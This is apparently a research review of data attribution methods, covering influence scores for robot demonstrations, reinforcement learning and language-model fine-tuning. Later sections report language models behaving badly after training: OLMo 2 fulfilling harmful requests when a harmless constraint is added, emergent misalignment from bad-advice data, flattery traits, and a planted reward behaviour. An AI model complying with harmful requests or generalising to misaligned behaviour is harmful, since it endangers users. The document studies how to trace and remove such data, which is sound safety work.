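CUPID, the method of Agia and colleagues, attributes success directly. It applies the score-function estimator to rollouts, complete runs of the robot attempting the task. Each rollout τ has a return R(τ) of +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. For every action a′ that the robot took in a situation s′, the method estimates how each demonstrated step (s, a) influenced the log-probability of that action. The influence of a whole demonstration on the expected return is then

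average over rollouts of (R(τ) / H) × Σ Σ [influence of (s, a) on log π(a′|s′)],

where the sums run over the steps of the rollout and of the demonstration, and H is the number of steps in each. A demonstration gains credit for making the actions in successful rollouts more likely, and loses credit for making the actions in failed ones more likely.

A failed rollout may contain many sensible actions before the one that caused the failure, and the formula assigns equal blame to all of them. This error averages out over many rollouts, because the same sensible actions also occur in successful ones.

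Developers can use the scores to remove the lowest-ranked demonstrations from a training set or add the highest-ranked ones from a new batch. Either way, the method adds up individual scores, so it ignores redundancy between demonstrations. Scoring the demonstrations takes about as much compute as training the policy.

Agia and colleagues varied the number of rollouts from 1 to 100 on three simulated tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark and measured the average quality of the selected demonstrations, using the benchmark's quality labels. This average settled at 25 to 50 rollouts for two simpler tasks, Lift and Square, and at 50 to 100 for Transport, which requires two arms. The scores therefore separate groups of better and worse demonstrations consistently, but this doesn't show that any one demonstration's score is accurate. Agia and colleagues argue that selection only requires ranking helpful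 demonstrations above harmful ones, which takes fewer rollouts than estimating each influence precisely.

They then retrained policies on the selected data with three seeds and tested each setting on 500 rollouts. The benefit of selection depended heavily on the task. Careful selection improved success on Transport, but on Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. On Lift, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance.

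DemInf scores demonstrations without running the policy. When the two methods were used to remove demonstrations, DemInf kept ones labeled as higher quality than those CUPID kept, but policies trained on CUPID's selection did as well or better. How good a demonstration looks to people is therefore an imperfect guide to its effect on success.

### Results on a real robot

The real-robot experiments used a single arm, with 25 rollouts to compute the scores and 25 to test each policy. In the Bookshelf task, the robot had to pull out a book. If another book lay on top, it had to pull vertically so that the upper book didn't fall. The 120 demonstrations linked the right movement to the colour of the background:

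- 60 showed a horizontal pull of a book with nothing on top, against a white background
- 20 showed a vertical pull from under another book, against a white background
- 40 showed a vertical pull from under another book, against a dark background

The policy trained on this mixture often pulled horizontally when it saw a white background, even with a book on top. It succeeded in 44% of the tests, all of which used a white background. After CUPID removed half of the demonstrations, mostly reducing the link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls, success rose to 84%.

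That is a change from 11 to 21 successes out of 25. If the two policies were equally good, a gap this wide would occur less than 1% of the time. The second policy's true success rate is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 95%. These trials also don't measure how much the result would vary if the policies were trained again.

Demo-SCORE, a rival method, trains a classifier to distinguish situations in successful rollouts from those in failed ones. It appeared to pick out the book on top, which was present when the robot failed, instead of the background that had triggered the wrong movement. An attribution method has an advantage here because it traces the robot's actions to training data, whereas the classifier only finds features that accompany failure.

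In the TuckBox task, the robot had to move a recycling bin under a shelf. There were 80 demonstrations of sliding the bin into place and 40 of first picking it up and putting it down in front of the shelf. For the tests, Agia and colleagues redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but was invisible to the robot. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Policies trained on data selected with CUPID picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of tests.

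The other methods favored tidy demonstrations, which did harm in this task. DemInf scored sliding higher because it looks smoother, and policies trained on the demonstrations it selected continued to slide. Adding a quality score to CUPID's ranking had the same effect, although this combination gave the best results on RoboMimic and on a rope-tying task, where clumsy demonstrations were the main problem.

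### What the scores measured when every rollout failed

The TuckBox result is hard to explain as an estimate of influence on success, because all the rollouts had a return of −1 and the score-function estimator is zero on average when the return is constant.

With only 25 rollouts, sampling noise could make the scores non-zero, but it would be as likely to favour sliding the bin as picking it up. CUPID favoured picking it up in two trials, one that removed demonstrations and one that added them. Noise alone would produce that result a quarter of the time, so luck isn't ruled out, but another explanation is more likely.

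The robot used a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps. The exact log-probability of such an action is hard to compute. A common substitute is the denoising loss, the squared error of the network's prediction of the noise, but Agia and colleagues found that it worked poorly. The training steps with the highest influence scores under this loss rarely resembled the rollout steps. They therefore replaced both the log-probability and the training loss with the average squared size of the network's output, which doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. Earlier work on image generators had found that this quantity predicts how deleting training data changes the loss better than the loss itself does.

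The gradient of this substitute need not average to zero over the policy's own actions. For example, suppose a toy policy's action is a single number, equal to its mean output plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The mean is θ₁ when the policy slides and θ₂ when it picks up the bin. Both means are 1, and the policy always slides. The gradient of the log-probability of an action a with respect to θ₁ is then a − 1, which averages to zero. The squared output is θ₁², and its gradient is 2 for every action.

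If the Hessian is 1 in each direction and every rollout has a return of −1, both kinds of demonstration have an expected score of zero with the log-probability. With the squared output, a sliding step in a demonstration has a score of −1 × 2 × 2 = −4, and a pick-up step has a score of zero. Sliding ranks lower because its gradients resemble those of the failed rollouts. If every rollout had succeeded, the scores would have been 4 and 0, and sliding would have ranked higher.

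The TuckBox scores therefore probably measured similarity to the behaviour that failed. One could check this by computing scores from each half of the rollouts and comparing the two rankings. They should agree if the scores measure similarity and be unrelated if the scores are noise.

Removing data that resemble a failure worked in this case because the demonstrations contained another strategy that succeeded. It could make the policy worse if the policy failed because it had too little training data for a skill. For example, if a robot always fumbles a difficult grasp, its rollouts resemble the demonstrations of that grasp, so this rule could remove the demonstrations the robot most needs.

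Even a perfect influence estimate would have helped little here, because the success rate was probably flat at zero. Removing many sliding demonstrations at once made the policy switch strategies, a jump that a first-order estimate can't predict. Bookshelf is better evidence for weighting by return. With 44% successes, the average return was only −0.12, so any part of the scores due to plain similarity should have been small compared with the contrast between successes and failures.

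CUPID's data selections also improved π₀, a large robot model pretrained on many tasks, when Agia and colleagues fine-tuned it for the rope-tying and TuckBox tasks. The selections were based on rollouts of smaller diffusion policies, which suggests that the scores reflected general faults in the data, such as clumsy movements and an unreliable strategy.

### Using held-out demonstrations instead of rollouts

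In *DataMIL*, Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) try to find useful examples for a new task in a large collection of data from other tasks, robots and laboratories. They keep loss as the target because real rollouts are slow and can be dangerous. They score a policy by its average imitation loss on a few demonstrations of the new task, negated so that higher is better. This score is differentiable and needs no rollouts during selection.

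They estimate each example's effect on this surrogate either by training policies on many random subsets and fitting a regression, as with datamodels, or by differentiating through the last 100 steps of training. To reduce noise, they score whole demonstrations or short segments instead of single timesteps.

Dass and colleagues tested the surrogate by changing only the target, which few of the language-model trials did. On four tasks from the simulated benchmark MetaWorld, they fitted one regression to the success rate in rollouts and another to the held-out loss. They then trained a policy on the top 10% of the data ranked by each regression and compared success rates. Selecting by loss led to slightly lower success than selecting by success itself, and replacing the regression with differentiation through training lowered success slightly further. On the task they examined most closely,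 training on all the data achieved about a seventh of the success rate of training on any of the three selections.

This is some of the best evidence that loss can replace success as the measure for choosing data. But the choice was fairly easy, as in some of the language-model trials, because the pool combined expert demonstrations of 50 tasks with about three times as much data from a reinforcement-learning agent that succeeded 21% of the time.

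The regression on success also had noisier data, because a success rate from a few rollouts has sampling noise that the loss on a fixed set of demonstrations does not. The gap between the two selections is small because loss, though the wrong target, is easier to measure. With more rollouts per policy, selecting by success might have had a larger advantage.

Weighting all steps equally is not ideal. Dass and colleagues significantly improved selection on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, by doubling the weight of the loss on steps just before a grasp. A developer who knows which moments decide a task can therefore make the surrogate track success more closely without running the robot.

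On real robots, they selected at most 1% of a very large pool and trained on that selection together with the target demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent. The similarity column shows the best result for each task from four methods that look for data resembling the target demonstrations, and the best method varied by task.

| Task | Trials | Target demonstrations only | Plus random data | Plus data chosen by similarity | Plus data chosen by DataMIL |
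|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 14 | 21.4 | 35.7 | 57.1 | 50.0 |
| Pouch | 17 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 41.2 | 70.6 |
| Sink | 39 | 33.3 | 43.6 | 46.2 | 64.1 |
| Three tasks together | 32 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 50.0 | 59.4 |

DataMIL beat random selection on every task, including the sink task, whose robot never appears in the pool. Each method had only one training run per task and few trials, so these results are less certain than they look. In the ball task, DataMIL trailed the best similarity method by a single trial, or 7 points. On LIBERO, DataMIL averaged 37.8% success over five seeds, slightly above the best similarity method (36.4%) and well above training on all the data (27.7%).

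### Choosing simulated demonstrations for real robots

Simulators can produce many demonstrations, but some of these demonstrations teach behaviour that works only in the simulator. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends CUPID to choose simulated demonstrations for training a real robot. It keeps a demonstration's influence on each rollout separate instead of immediately adding the influences up.

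Suppose demonstrations A and B each have influences of 3, 1 and 1 on three successful rollouts, and demonstration C has influences of 1, 1 and 2. Their totals are 5, 5 and 4, so CUPID would choose A and B. TUCO splits each list into a part along the returns, which gives the same ranking as the total, and a remainder that describes how the influences differ between rollouts. After choosing A, it gives C a bonus because C's remainder points in a different direction from A's, while B's is identical to A's. TUCO also gives priority to demonstrations with a positive total. NASH similarly keeps a separate Shapley value for each validation item.

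For the real-robot trials, Zhu and colleagues took the rollouts from a policy trained in simulation. They used ten recorded successes per task and gave each a return of +1. They also used these ten recordings as the real demonstrations for training, and each method added 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations. They then tested each policy in 40 trials per task. The table gives success rates in percent.

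| Training data | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 15.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Real and all simulated | 17.5 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Real and 600 random simulated | 7.5 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 |
| Real and 600 chosen by DataMIL | 22.5 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 62.5 |
| Real and 600 chosen by CUPID | 75.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Real and 600 chosen by TUCO | 82.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 |

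The return is constant here too, but this doesn't cause the same problem as in TuckBox. Those rollouts were all of the policy's attempts, whereas these were only its successes. For a policy with a success rate P,

∇P = P × E[∇log π(τ) | success],

where log π(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions in a rollout. The average gradient over successful rollouts therefore points in the same direction as the gradient of the success rate, as long as the recorded successes are typical of all successes. If the policy almost always succeeded, the average would be close to zero and ten rollouts would mostly measure noise. Zhu and colleagues also use loss gradients in practice, so plain similarity to the successful behaviour may contribute to the scores, as similarity to failure probably did in TuckBox.

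The table can't settle whether CUPID's use of outcomes works better than DataMIL's use of loss, although it seems to show that it does. When every return is +1, CUPID attributes the total log-probability of the actions in the ten successful rollouts. Imitation loss on those rollouts measures nearly the same thing with the opposite sign, and the same rollouts were the only real demonstrations available to DataMIL. The large gap on Peg and the reverse gap on CupCake therefore probably come from differences between the attribution methods or from chance in training, not from the choice of target.

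TUCO's gain over using the full dataset was statistically significant on all three tasks. Its gain over random selection was significant on Peg and CupCake but not on StackCube. The tests are based on trial counts, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

It is less certain whether TUCO improves on CUPID. On Peg, TUCO had only three more successes out of 40. In a larger set of experiments, which took demonstrations from one simulator and used another as the target, TUCO beat ranking by total influence alone by an average of 2.1 points. The gain was 3.0 points when the selection was a quarter of the pool or less, which makes sense because redundant choices use up more of a small selection.

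### When the policy collects its own training data

Robots trained by imitation learn from a fixed set of demonstrations, whereas an agent in online reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts. In each round of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm, the current policy collects a batch of experience and the algorithm uses it to update the policy. The updated policy then collects the next batch.

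When a reinforcement-learning agent collects its own training data, deleting one record changes the policy, which changes the data collected later, which changes the policy again. Leave-one-out retraining therefore has to collect new data after the deletion rather than reuse the remaining records from the original run. The same feedback occurs when language models learn from their own scored answers.

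*A Snapshot of Influence*, by Hu and colleagues, avoids the loop by looking at one round at a time. It treats the collected batch as fixed and estimates how each record affects the update in that round. The target is a weighted log-probability,

f(θ) = E[log π(a|s) × Â(s, a)],

where the average is over actions taken by a reference policy and Â is the action's estimated advantage over the policy's average behaviour. The score of a record is the product of its gradient and the gradient of f, as in TracIn, and a positive score marks a helpful record.

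If the advantages are exact, f has the same slope as the expected return at the reference policy, but the two diverge further from that policy. Suppose an agent chooses between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0, with a probability of 0.5 for each. The advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, so f = 0.25 log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the action that earns 1. At p = 0.5, both f and the expected return have a slope of 1 with respect to p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the return by 0.40 and f by 0.55. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 increases the return by 0.49 and f by 1.15. f can therefore give too much weight to large changes in decisions that the agent already gets right. This matters less within one round, when the policy changes little.

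Hu and colleagues used the scores to remove harmful records from a batch before the policy learned from it. They found that agents then needed less experience. The improvement was in actual return, so the surrogate was good enough for filtering. A rough score may be enough for that, since many of the harmful records had badly wrong advantage estimates.

### Following influence over several rounds

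A record's effect in its own round can differ from its later effect. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Some records that helped to stabilise the craft looked harmful at first but improved the policy after several more rounds. One-round scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode.

Their counterfactual removes one use of a record from one update, continues training with newly collected data, and measures the change in the target at the end. RL-IF estimates this change without retraining. Removing the record from a batch of b records first shifts the parameters by Δ = (η/b) ∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate. The method then follows the shift through every later update:

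new Δ = A × (Δ before this update) + B × (Δ at the start of this round).

A is the identity matrix minus the learning rate times the Hessian of the batch loss. It describes how ordinary training preserves or reduces the shift. B describes how the shifted policy collects different data. It multiplies the loss gradient of each new record by the gradient of that record's log-probability, which applies the score-function idea again, this time to the training data. B is zero in the original round because the policy has already collected the batch. The product of ∇f and the final Δ gives the influence on the target.

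Liu and colleagues checked these estimates by removing subsets of the data and retraining over two consecutive rounds. In the second round, the changed policy collected new data. The table gives the LDS and its reported uncertainty for two simulated walking tasks.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 ± 0.06 | −0.06 ± 0.03 |
| TracIn | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |
| RL-IF without the data-collection term | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
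| Full RL-IF | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, but its agreement with retraining was still weak. The method's stated target is the advantage-weighted log-probability under the final policy, so these figures are best read as agreement on that target. They don't show how well RL-IF predicts changes in actual return, which could be harder because the target is only a surrogate for return and because episodes are random.

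Some of the weakness may arise because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used Adam. Deng and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch greatly reduced accuracy in supervised training.

The data-collection term made almost no difference, and leaving it out saves computation. But the test measured its effect over only one later round. Liu and colleagues prove that the term's relative effect grows slowly over more rounds if the learning rate shrinks in a particular way and the gradients are bounded. They say it may matter more in other settings.

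They then used the scores without this term in a filtering method called RINSE. It trains normally for a window of up to five rounds, stopping early if the return falls. It then scores all the records collected in the window, removes those with the most negative scores, returns to the policy from the start of the window, and trains again on the remaining records. The table compares RINSE with the one-round filter of Hu and colleagues. Each figure is a percentage of what standard PPO needed to reach the same performance.

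| Environment | Data, one-round filter | Data, RINSE | Time, one-round filter | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86 | 75 | 110 | 103 |
| HalfCheetah | 58 | 45 | 75 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 53 | 50 | 76 | 90 |
| BipedalWalker | 75 | 47 | 95 | 68 |
| Hopper | 72 | 64 | 95 | 89 |
| FrozenLake | 64 | 54 | 133 | 116 |

RINSE needed less data than the one-round filter in all six environments and less time in five. It also had the highest peak return in every environment, though the lead was tiny in some. In Ant, RINSE's peak was 1,643, against 862 with the one-round filter and 734 with standard PPO, but RINSE's peak varied a lot between runs. In LunarLander, both filters reached about 195, roughly twice the peak of standard PPO.

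These results are for actual return, unlike the LDS figures, and are another case of weakly accurate scores producing a useful selection. But RINSE, unlike the other filter, also retrains over several rounds, so following influence for longer may not explain the whole gain.

Liu and colleagues also applied RINSE to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, using a learned toxicity classifier to reward harmless text. RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as the standard method and more than twice as fast as the one-round filter.

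Testing RL-IF against return would require averaging each retrained policy's return over many episodes. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 300, and removing different subsets changes a policy's expected return with a standard deviation of 20, 225 episodes per policy would leave measurement noise as large as the effect. This noise would reduce even a perfect correlation to about 0.71. With 900 episodes, the highest measurable correlation would be about 0.89. That many episodes would be impractical on a real robot but feasible in a fast simulator.

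## Correlations across trained models, for accuracy and for judge scores

Comparing a surrogate with the metric across a set of trained models isolates the error that comes from the choice of surrogate. This comparison requires no attribution, but it doesn't show which training examples made one model better than another.

### Probability on the wrong options

Many multiple-choice benchmarks compute the probability that a model gives to the text of each option, and mark the model correct if the right option has the highest probability. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly the score at each step of this calculation correlated with training compute, for each question in twelve benchmarks and across five families of language models.

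On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the listed options cut that share to about 40%. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

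Much of the correlation is lost when the wrong options enter the calculation, before answers are scored as right or wrong. Loss on the right answer ignores how the model divides the remaining probability. If the right answer to a question with four options has probability 0.4, the model is correct when the other three share the rest equally, at 0.2 each, and wrong when one of them gets all 0.6.

More training often makes both right and wrong options more likely, because the model learns the vocabulary and style of the subject. Suppose some training data raise the right answer's probability from 0.010 to 0.020 and the only wrong option's from 0.008 to 0.030. These are probabilities of whole phrases, so they needn't add up to 1.

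| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Total probability of all options | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| Right answer's share of that total | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Right answer minus likeliest wrong one | 0.002 | −0.010 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

Loss on the right answer falls by 0.69, so attribution based on loss would score these data as helpful, even though they turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The third and fourth measures fall along with accuracy, and both can serve as surrogates for it. The only extra step is to run the model on the wrong options too.

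Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that when probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer, so these shifts don't cancel out. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the options' probabilities, is smoother than accuracy, but it correlated with compute about as weakly as the right answer's share did.

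These correlations are with compute, not directly between loss and accuracy, and most models within a family were trained on the same data. Accuracy on a single question also takes only two values, which limits how well it can correlate with anything. The results explain how loss can change without a matching change in accuracy, but not how often this happens when the training data changes.

### Choosing between pretraining corpora

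Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, did vary the data. They trained language models on 25 pretraining corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. They then measured decision accuracy, the share of all 300 pairs of corpora for which the small models correctly predict which corpus gives the higher mean accuracy across seeds at 1 billion parameters.

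Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models gave a decision accuracy of about 80% over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. None of the eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several model sizes had higher decision accuracy for the same compute.

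Magnusson and colleagues also replaced the small models' accuracy with each of the other measures in the table above, adjusted for the length of the answers. For most small models, the probability of the right answer and the total probability of all options predicted the winner at least as well as any other measure. With these two, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on several benchmarks, including MMLU, using 0.01% of the large models' compute. When the smaller experiments used more than about a tenth of the large models' compute, accuracy and the measures that penalise wrong options tended to predict better than these two.

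This seems to conflict with the argument about wrong options, since the best measures for small models either ignore those options or count them in the model's favour. Noise probably explains the difference. Suppose the probability of the right answer has a correlation of 0.75 with the large models' accuracy and almost no noise. The small models' own accuracy would have a correlation of 0.95 if it were measured perfectly, but noise halves that to 0.475. Choosing by probability then gives the right corpus 77% of the time, and choosing by accuracy only 66%. In a larger model, where noise reduces the 0.95 by only a tenth, choosing by accuracy gives the right corpus 83% of the time. The robot experiments of Dass and colleagues involve the same trade-off.

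The results also depended on the task. On two programming benchmarks, the accuracy of small models had almost no predictive value, while the probability they gave to correct solutions reached a decision accuracy of about 80%. On two maths benchmarks, neither measure predicted the large models' accuracy much better than guessing, but decision accuracy exceeded 80% when the target was the large models' probability of the correct solution. Loss may be a poor surrogate for accuracy in maths, or models with 1 billion parameters may solve too few of the problems for their accuracy to rank the corpora reliably.

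Some of the wrong decisions come from noise in the target. Accuracy at 1 billion parameters varied between seeds by up to 2 percentage points for some corpora. In those cases, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the corpus that scores higher in a close pair may not be the better one. The 300 pairs are also far from independent, because many of the corpora are filtered or mixed versions of the same few sources.

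### Persona vectors and judge scores

When the metric is a judge's rating, there may be no right answer whose probability could serve as a surrogate. One alternative uses the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads a text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the average activation for responses that show a trait, such as flattery, minus the average for responses that don't. Training on a response whose activations lie further along this vector should push the model further towards the trait.

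Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, they found strong correlations between how training data project onto a persona vector and how the model's behaviour changes after fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* reports that they also showed the vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will produce a trait.

The projection score for a prompt x with training response y is

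v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where v is the persona vector, a is the average activation over the response, and y′ is the response the model would have given before fine-tuning. If the training response projects to 3.0 and the model's own response to 0.5, the score is 2.5. If the model's own response already projects to 2.8, the score is only 0.2, because there is little left to learn. A faster version leaves out y′ and would score both examples as 3.0.

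*Concept Influence* derives this score from the influence function. It takes the projection v · a(x′) on a test prompt x′ as the measurement, which is differentiable. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, and g the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The influence is then

−vᵀ J(x′) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ g.

Replacing both H and the product J(x′) J(x)ᵀ with the identity matrix leaves −v · g. Training pushes the activations in the direction −g, so the last step replaces −g with the difference between the two responses' activations.

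The second replacement makes the strongest assumption, that a change to the activations for one prompt carries over equally to every other prompt. The score therefore no longer depends on the test prompt. This assumption should be more accurate when the training and test prompts are similar.

The retraining experiments fit this. *Concept Influence* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad data makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. A judge model rated how "evil" its answers were, from 0 to 100. Removing the training examples with the highest attribution scores before retraining lowered the rating substantially. Projections did better than ordinary influence functions on the datasets of bad medical advice and extreme opinions, which resemble the test questions. They were less reliable on incorrect maths solutions, where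 the faster version sometimes failed completely. Computing influence on the projection, keeping the Hessian and the derivatives, gave the best results on all four datasets.

Half of each dataset was harmless, so a method could do well just by separating the two halves. On OASST1, a collection of real conversations with an assistant, the differences were much smaller. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset raised the evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% with the lowest projections gave a rating of 0.8 and the same score for following instructions.

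Projections are also faster to compute than influence functions. For 1,000 examples, the full projection score took 142 seconds and the faster version took 57. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, and they also need a Hessian estimate beforehand.

Some traits may not have their own direction. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on different traits and measured how each copy's activations shifted on neutral prompts. All the shifts pointed partly the same way, and this shared component made up about half of their length. Traits that were opposites in behaviour did not have opposite shifts, and only one of six groups of traits found in behaviour reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. Persona vectors are computed differently, by contrasting responses with and without a trait, but a projection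 that picks up the shared component would measure how much an example changes the model in general, not how much it promotes the trait.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

In most experiments on harmful behaviour, researchers add the bad data to the training set themselves. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* instead traces a behaviour that arose unplanned in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Preference training had made the model more likely to fulfil a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. Before that training, the model almost always refused.

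The surrogate is an activation direction, which the researchers computed by subtracting the activations of a refusal from those of a harmful response and averaging over 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour. Adding this direction to the earlier model's activations raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on prompts with a harmless instruction, which is good evidence that the direction affects the behaviour. The researchers then compared the direction with the difference between the preferred and rejected responses in each of the 378,341 training pairs, and removed the pairs with the highest cosine similarity.

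GPT-5-mini judged 100 responses to each of 120 prompts and counted 7.63% as harmful before any training pairs were removed. The table gives the percentage after removing different numbers of pairs and repeating the preference training. For the third row, a language model read the pairs directly and ranked them by how much more toxic the preferred response was.

| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
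|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
| Gradients (*LESS*) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 |
| Judge reading the data | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |
| Activation direction | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |

All three methods clearly beat random removal in most cases, but their ranking is uncertain. The published error margins cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. The three random-removal models and the original model, which should be nearly equivalent, range from 6.67% to 8.18%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If other runs vary as much, the 0.75-point gap between the activation direction and the judge at 30,000 pairs could easily be due to chance.

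Reading the data worked well here because the fault was visible. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The main advantage of the activation direction was that it was cheaper. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge.

Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the 30,000 pairs chosen by the activation direction lowered the harmful rate to 1.66%, while swapping them in random pairs lowered it to 4.96%. Random swaps weaken preference training as a whole, and the model rarely complied with harmful requests before that training, so part of the reduction may come from weaker training.

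The researchers also removed all pairs with responses from the four source models that were most overrepresented among the top-ranked pairs. With a variant of the activation method, this lowered the rate to 1.17%, the best result. But those four models had written the preferred response in about 93,000 pairs, a quarter of the dataset, so this removed much more data than the other removals did. A fair control would remove the pairs from four other source models with a similar number of responses.

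### Bad advice, with the judge's score as the target

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) attribute the judge's score itself. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made it misaligned on unrelated questions. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, had Qwen 3 32B rate them from 0 to 9, and subtracted each question's average rating. They then weighted each answer's gradient by its centred rating, as in a score-function estimate.

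An answer rated below 3 counted as misaligned. The table gives the approximate share of misaligned answers after retraining without 20% of the examples. Each result is the average of 12 runs with different initial weights and data orders. WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, processed the training examples without using the fine-tuned model.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
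| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

Every example in this dataset is bad advice, so these differences can't come from separating good advice from bad. Paulo and colleagues also tested the middle of the ranking, which most selection trials leave out. They divided the examples into ten groups by influence and trained a model on each. Misalignment generally increased with influence, though not at every step. Compared with training on random examples, the misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the top group and about 20 points lower for the bottom group.

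A language model rated the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety and similar properties, in an attempt to find out what makes an example influential. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

In a version where half the advice was good, WildGuard ranked a random bad example as more harmful than a random good one 99.98% of the time, while the influence scores ranked the bad example higher only 92% of the time. Yet filtering by WildGuard changed misalignment no more than filtering by influence did, so recognising harmful text is a different task from predicting its effect on a particular model.

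The effects varied between models. For career and education advice, the influence scores of some pairs of models were negatively correlated, whereas scores from different seeds of one model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data usually worked less well with another model's scores than with OLMo's own.

The ranking may partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential 20% of examples also gave bad career advice less often, slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. Paulo and colleagues didn't compare their ranking with one computed from loss on fixed answers, so their results show that a judge-based target works, but not that it works better than loss.

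Researchers don't know the true causes of the behaviour in any of these cases. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) creates a case where they do, by giving a small language model extra reward during reinforcement learning for answering one nonsense word with another. Removing the attempts that earned the extra reward lowered the score for this behaviour by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three seeds, while removing equally many random attempts changed nothing. These were early runs without a full audit, and the behaviour was detected by exact match rather than by a judge. But the variation between seeds suggests that even when the causes are known exactly, removing them can have quite different effects from one seed to another.

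### From whole datasets to single examples

A surrogate that ranks datasets well can be useless for ranking the examples within them. Suppose each example's projection is its dataset's average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and its true effect on the trait is the same average plus independent noise of the same size. Averaging over 5,000 examples per dataset removes almost all of the noise. If the dataset averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation between projection and effect is about 0.998 across dataset averages, but zero across the examples within any one dataset.

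The high correlation is real and would help someone choose between datasets, but it doesn't show which 100 examples to delete from one of them. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the corpora of Magnusson and colleagues, because a measure that can identify which of two corpora gives better models may not identify the documents responsible.

Datasets also tend to differ in several ways at once. A set of harmful answers may be longer, more confident or more repetitive than a harmless set, and a projection could correlate with the judge's rating because of any of these differences. Training on subsets of a single dataset, as Paulo and colleagues did, reduces but doesn't remove this problem.

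### One judge in two roles

In both the OLMo 2 and the bad-advice experiments, the judge that rated the final models had also helped define the target, so a bias in that judge could make the selection look more successful than it was. Comparing with random removal wouldn't reveal such a bias, because removing random examples barely changes the answer features that the judge wrongly rewards or penalises.

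Paulo and colleagues found that their judge's ratings correlated at about 0.9 with those of GPT-4.1-mini. The result is therefore less likely to be due to a quirk of one judge, though two language models may share a bias. They also computed influence from only half of the questions and saw the same behaviour on the full set, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on particular questions.

For OLMo 2, a person labelled 250 responses that the judge had classified as harmful and 250 that it had classified as harmless, and agreed with the judge on 90.6% of them. The overall figure doesn't show which group the 47 disagreements came from. If these responses are typical of the original model's, the true harmful rate would be 6.2% if all 47 were in the harmful group and about 25% if all were in the harmless group, compared with the judge's 7.63%. Having people also label responses from the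 retrained models, without knowing which model wrote them, would show whether removal lowered the rate by as much as the judge's scores indicate.

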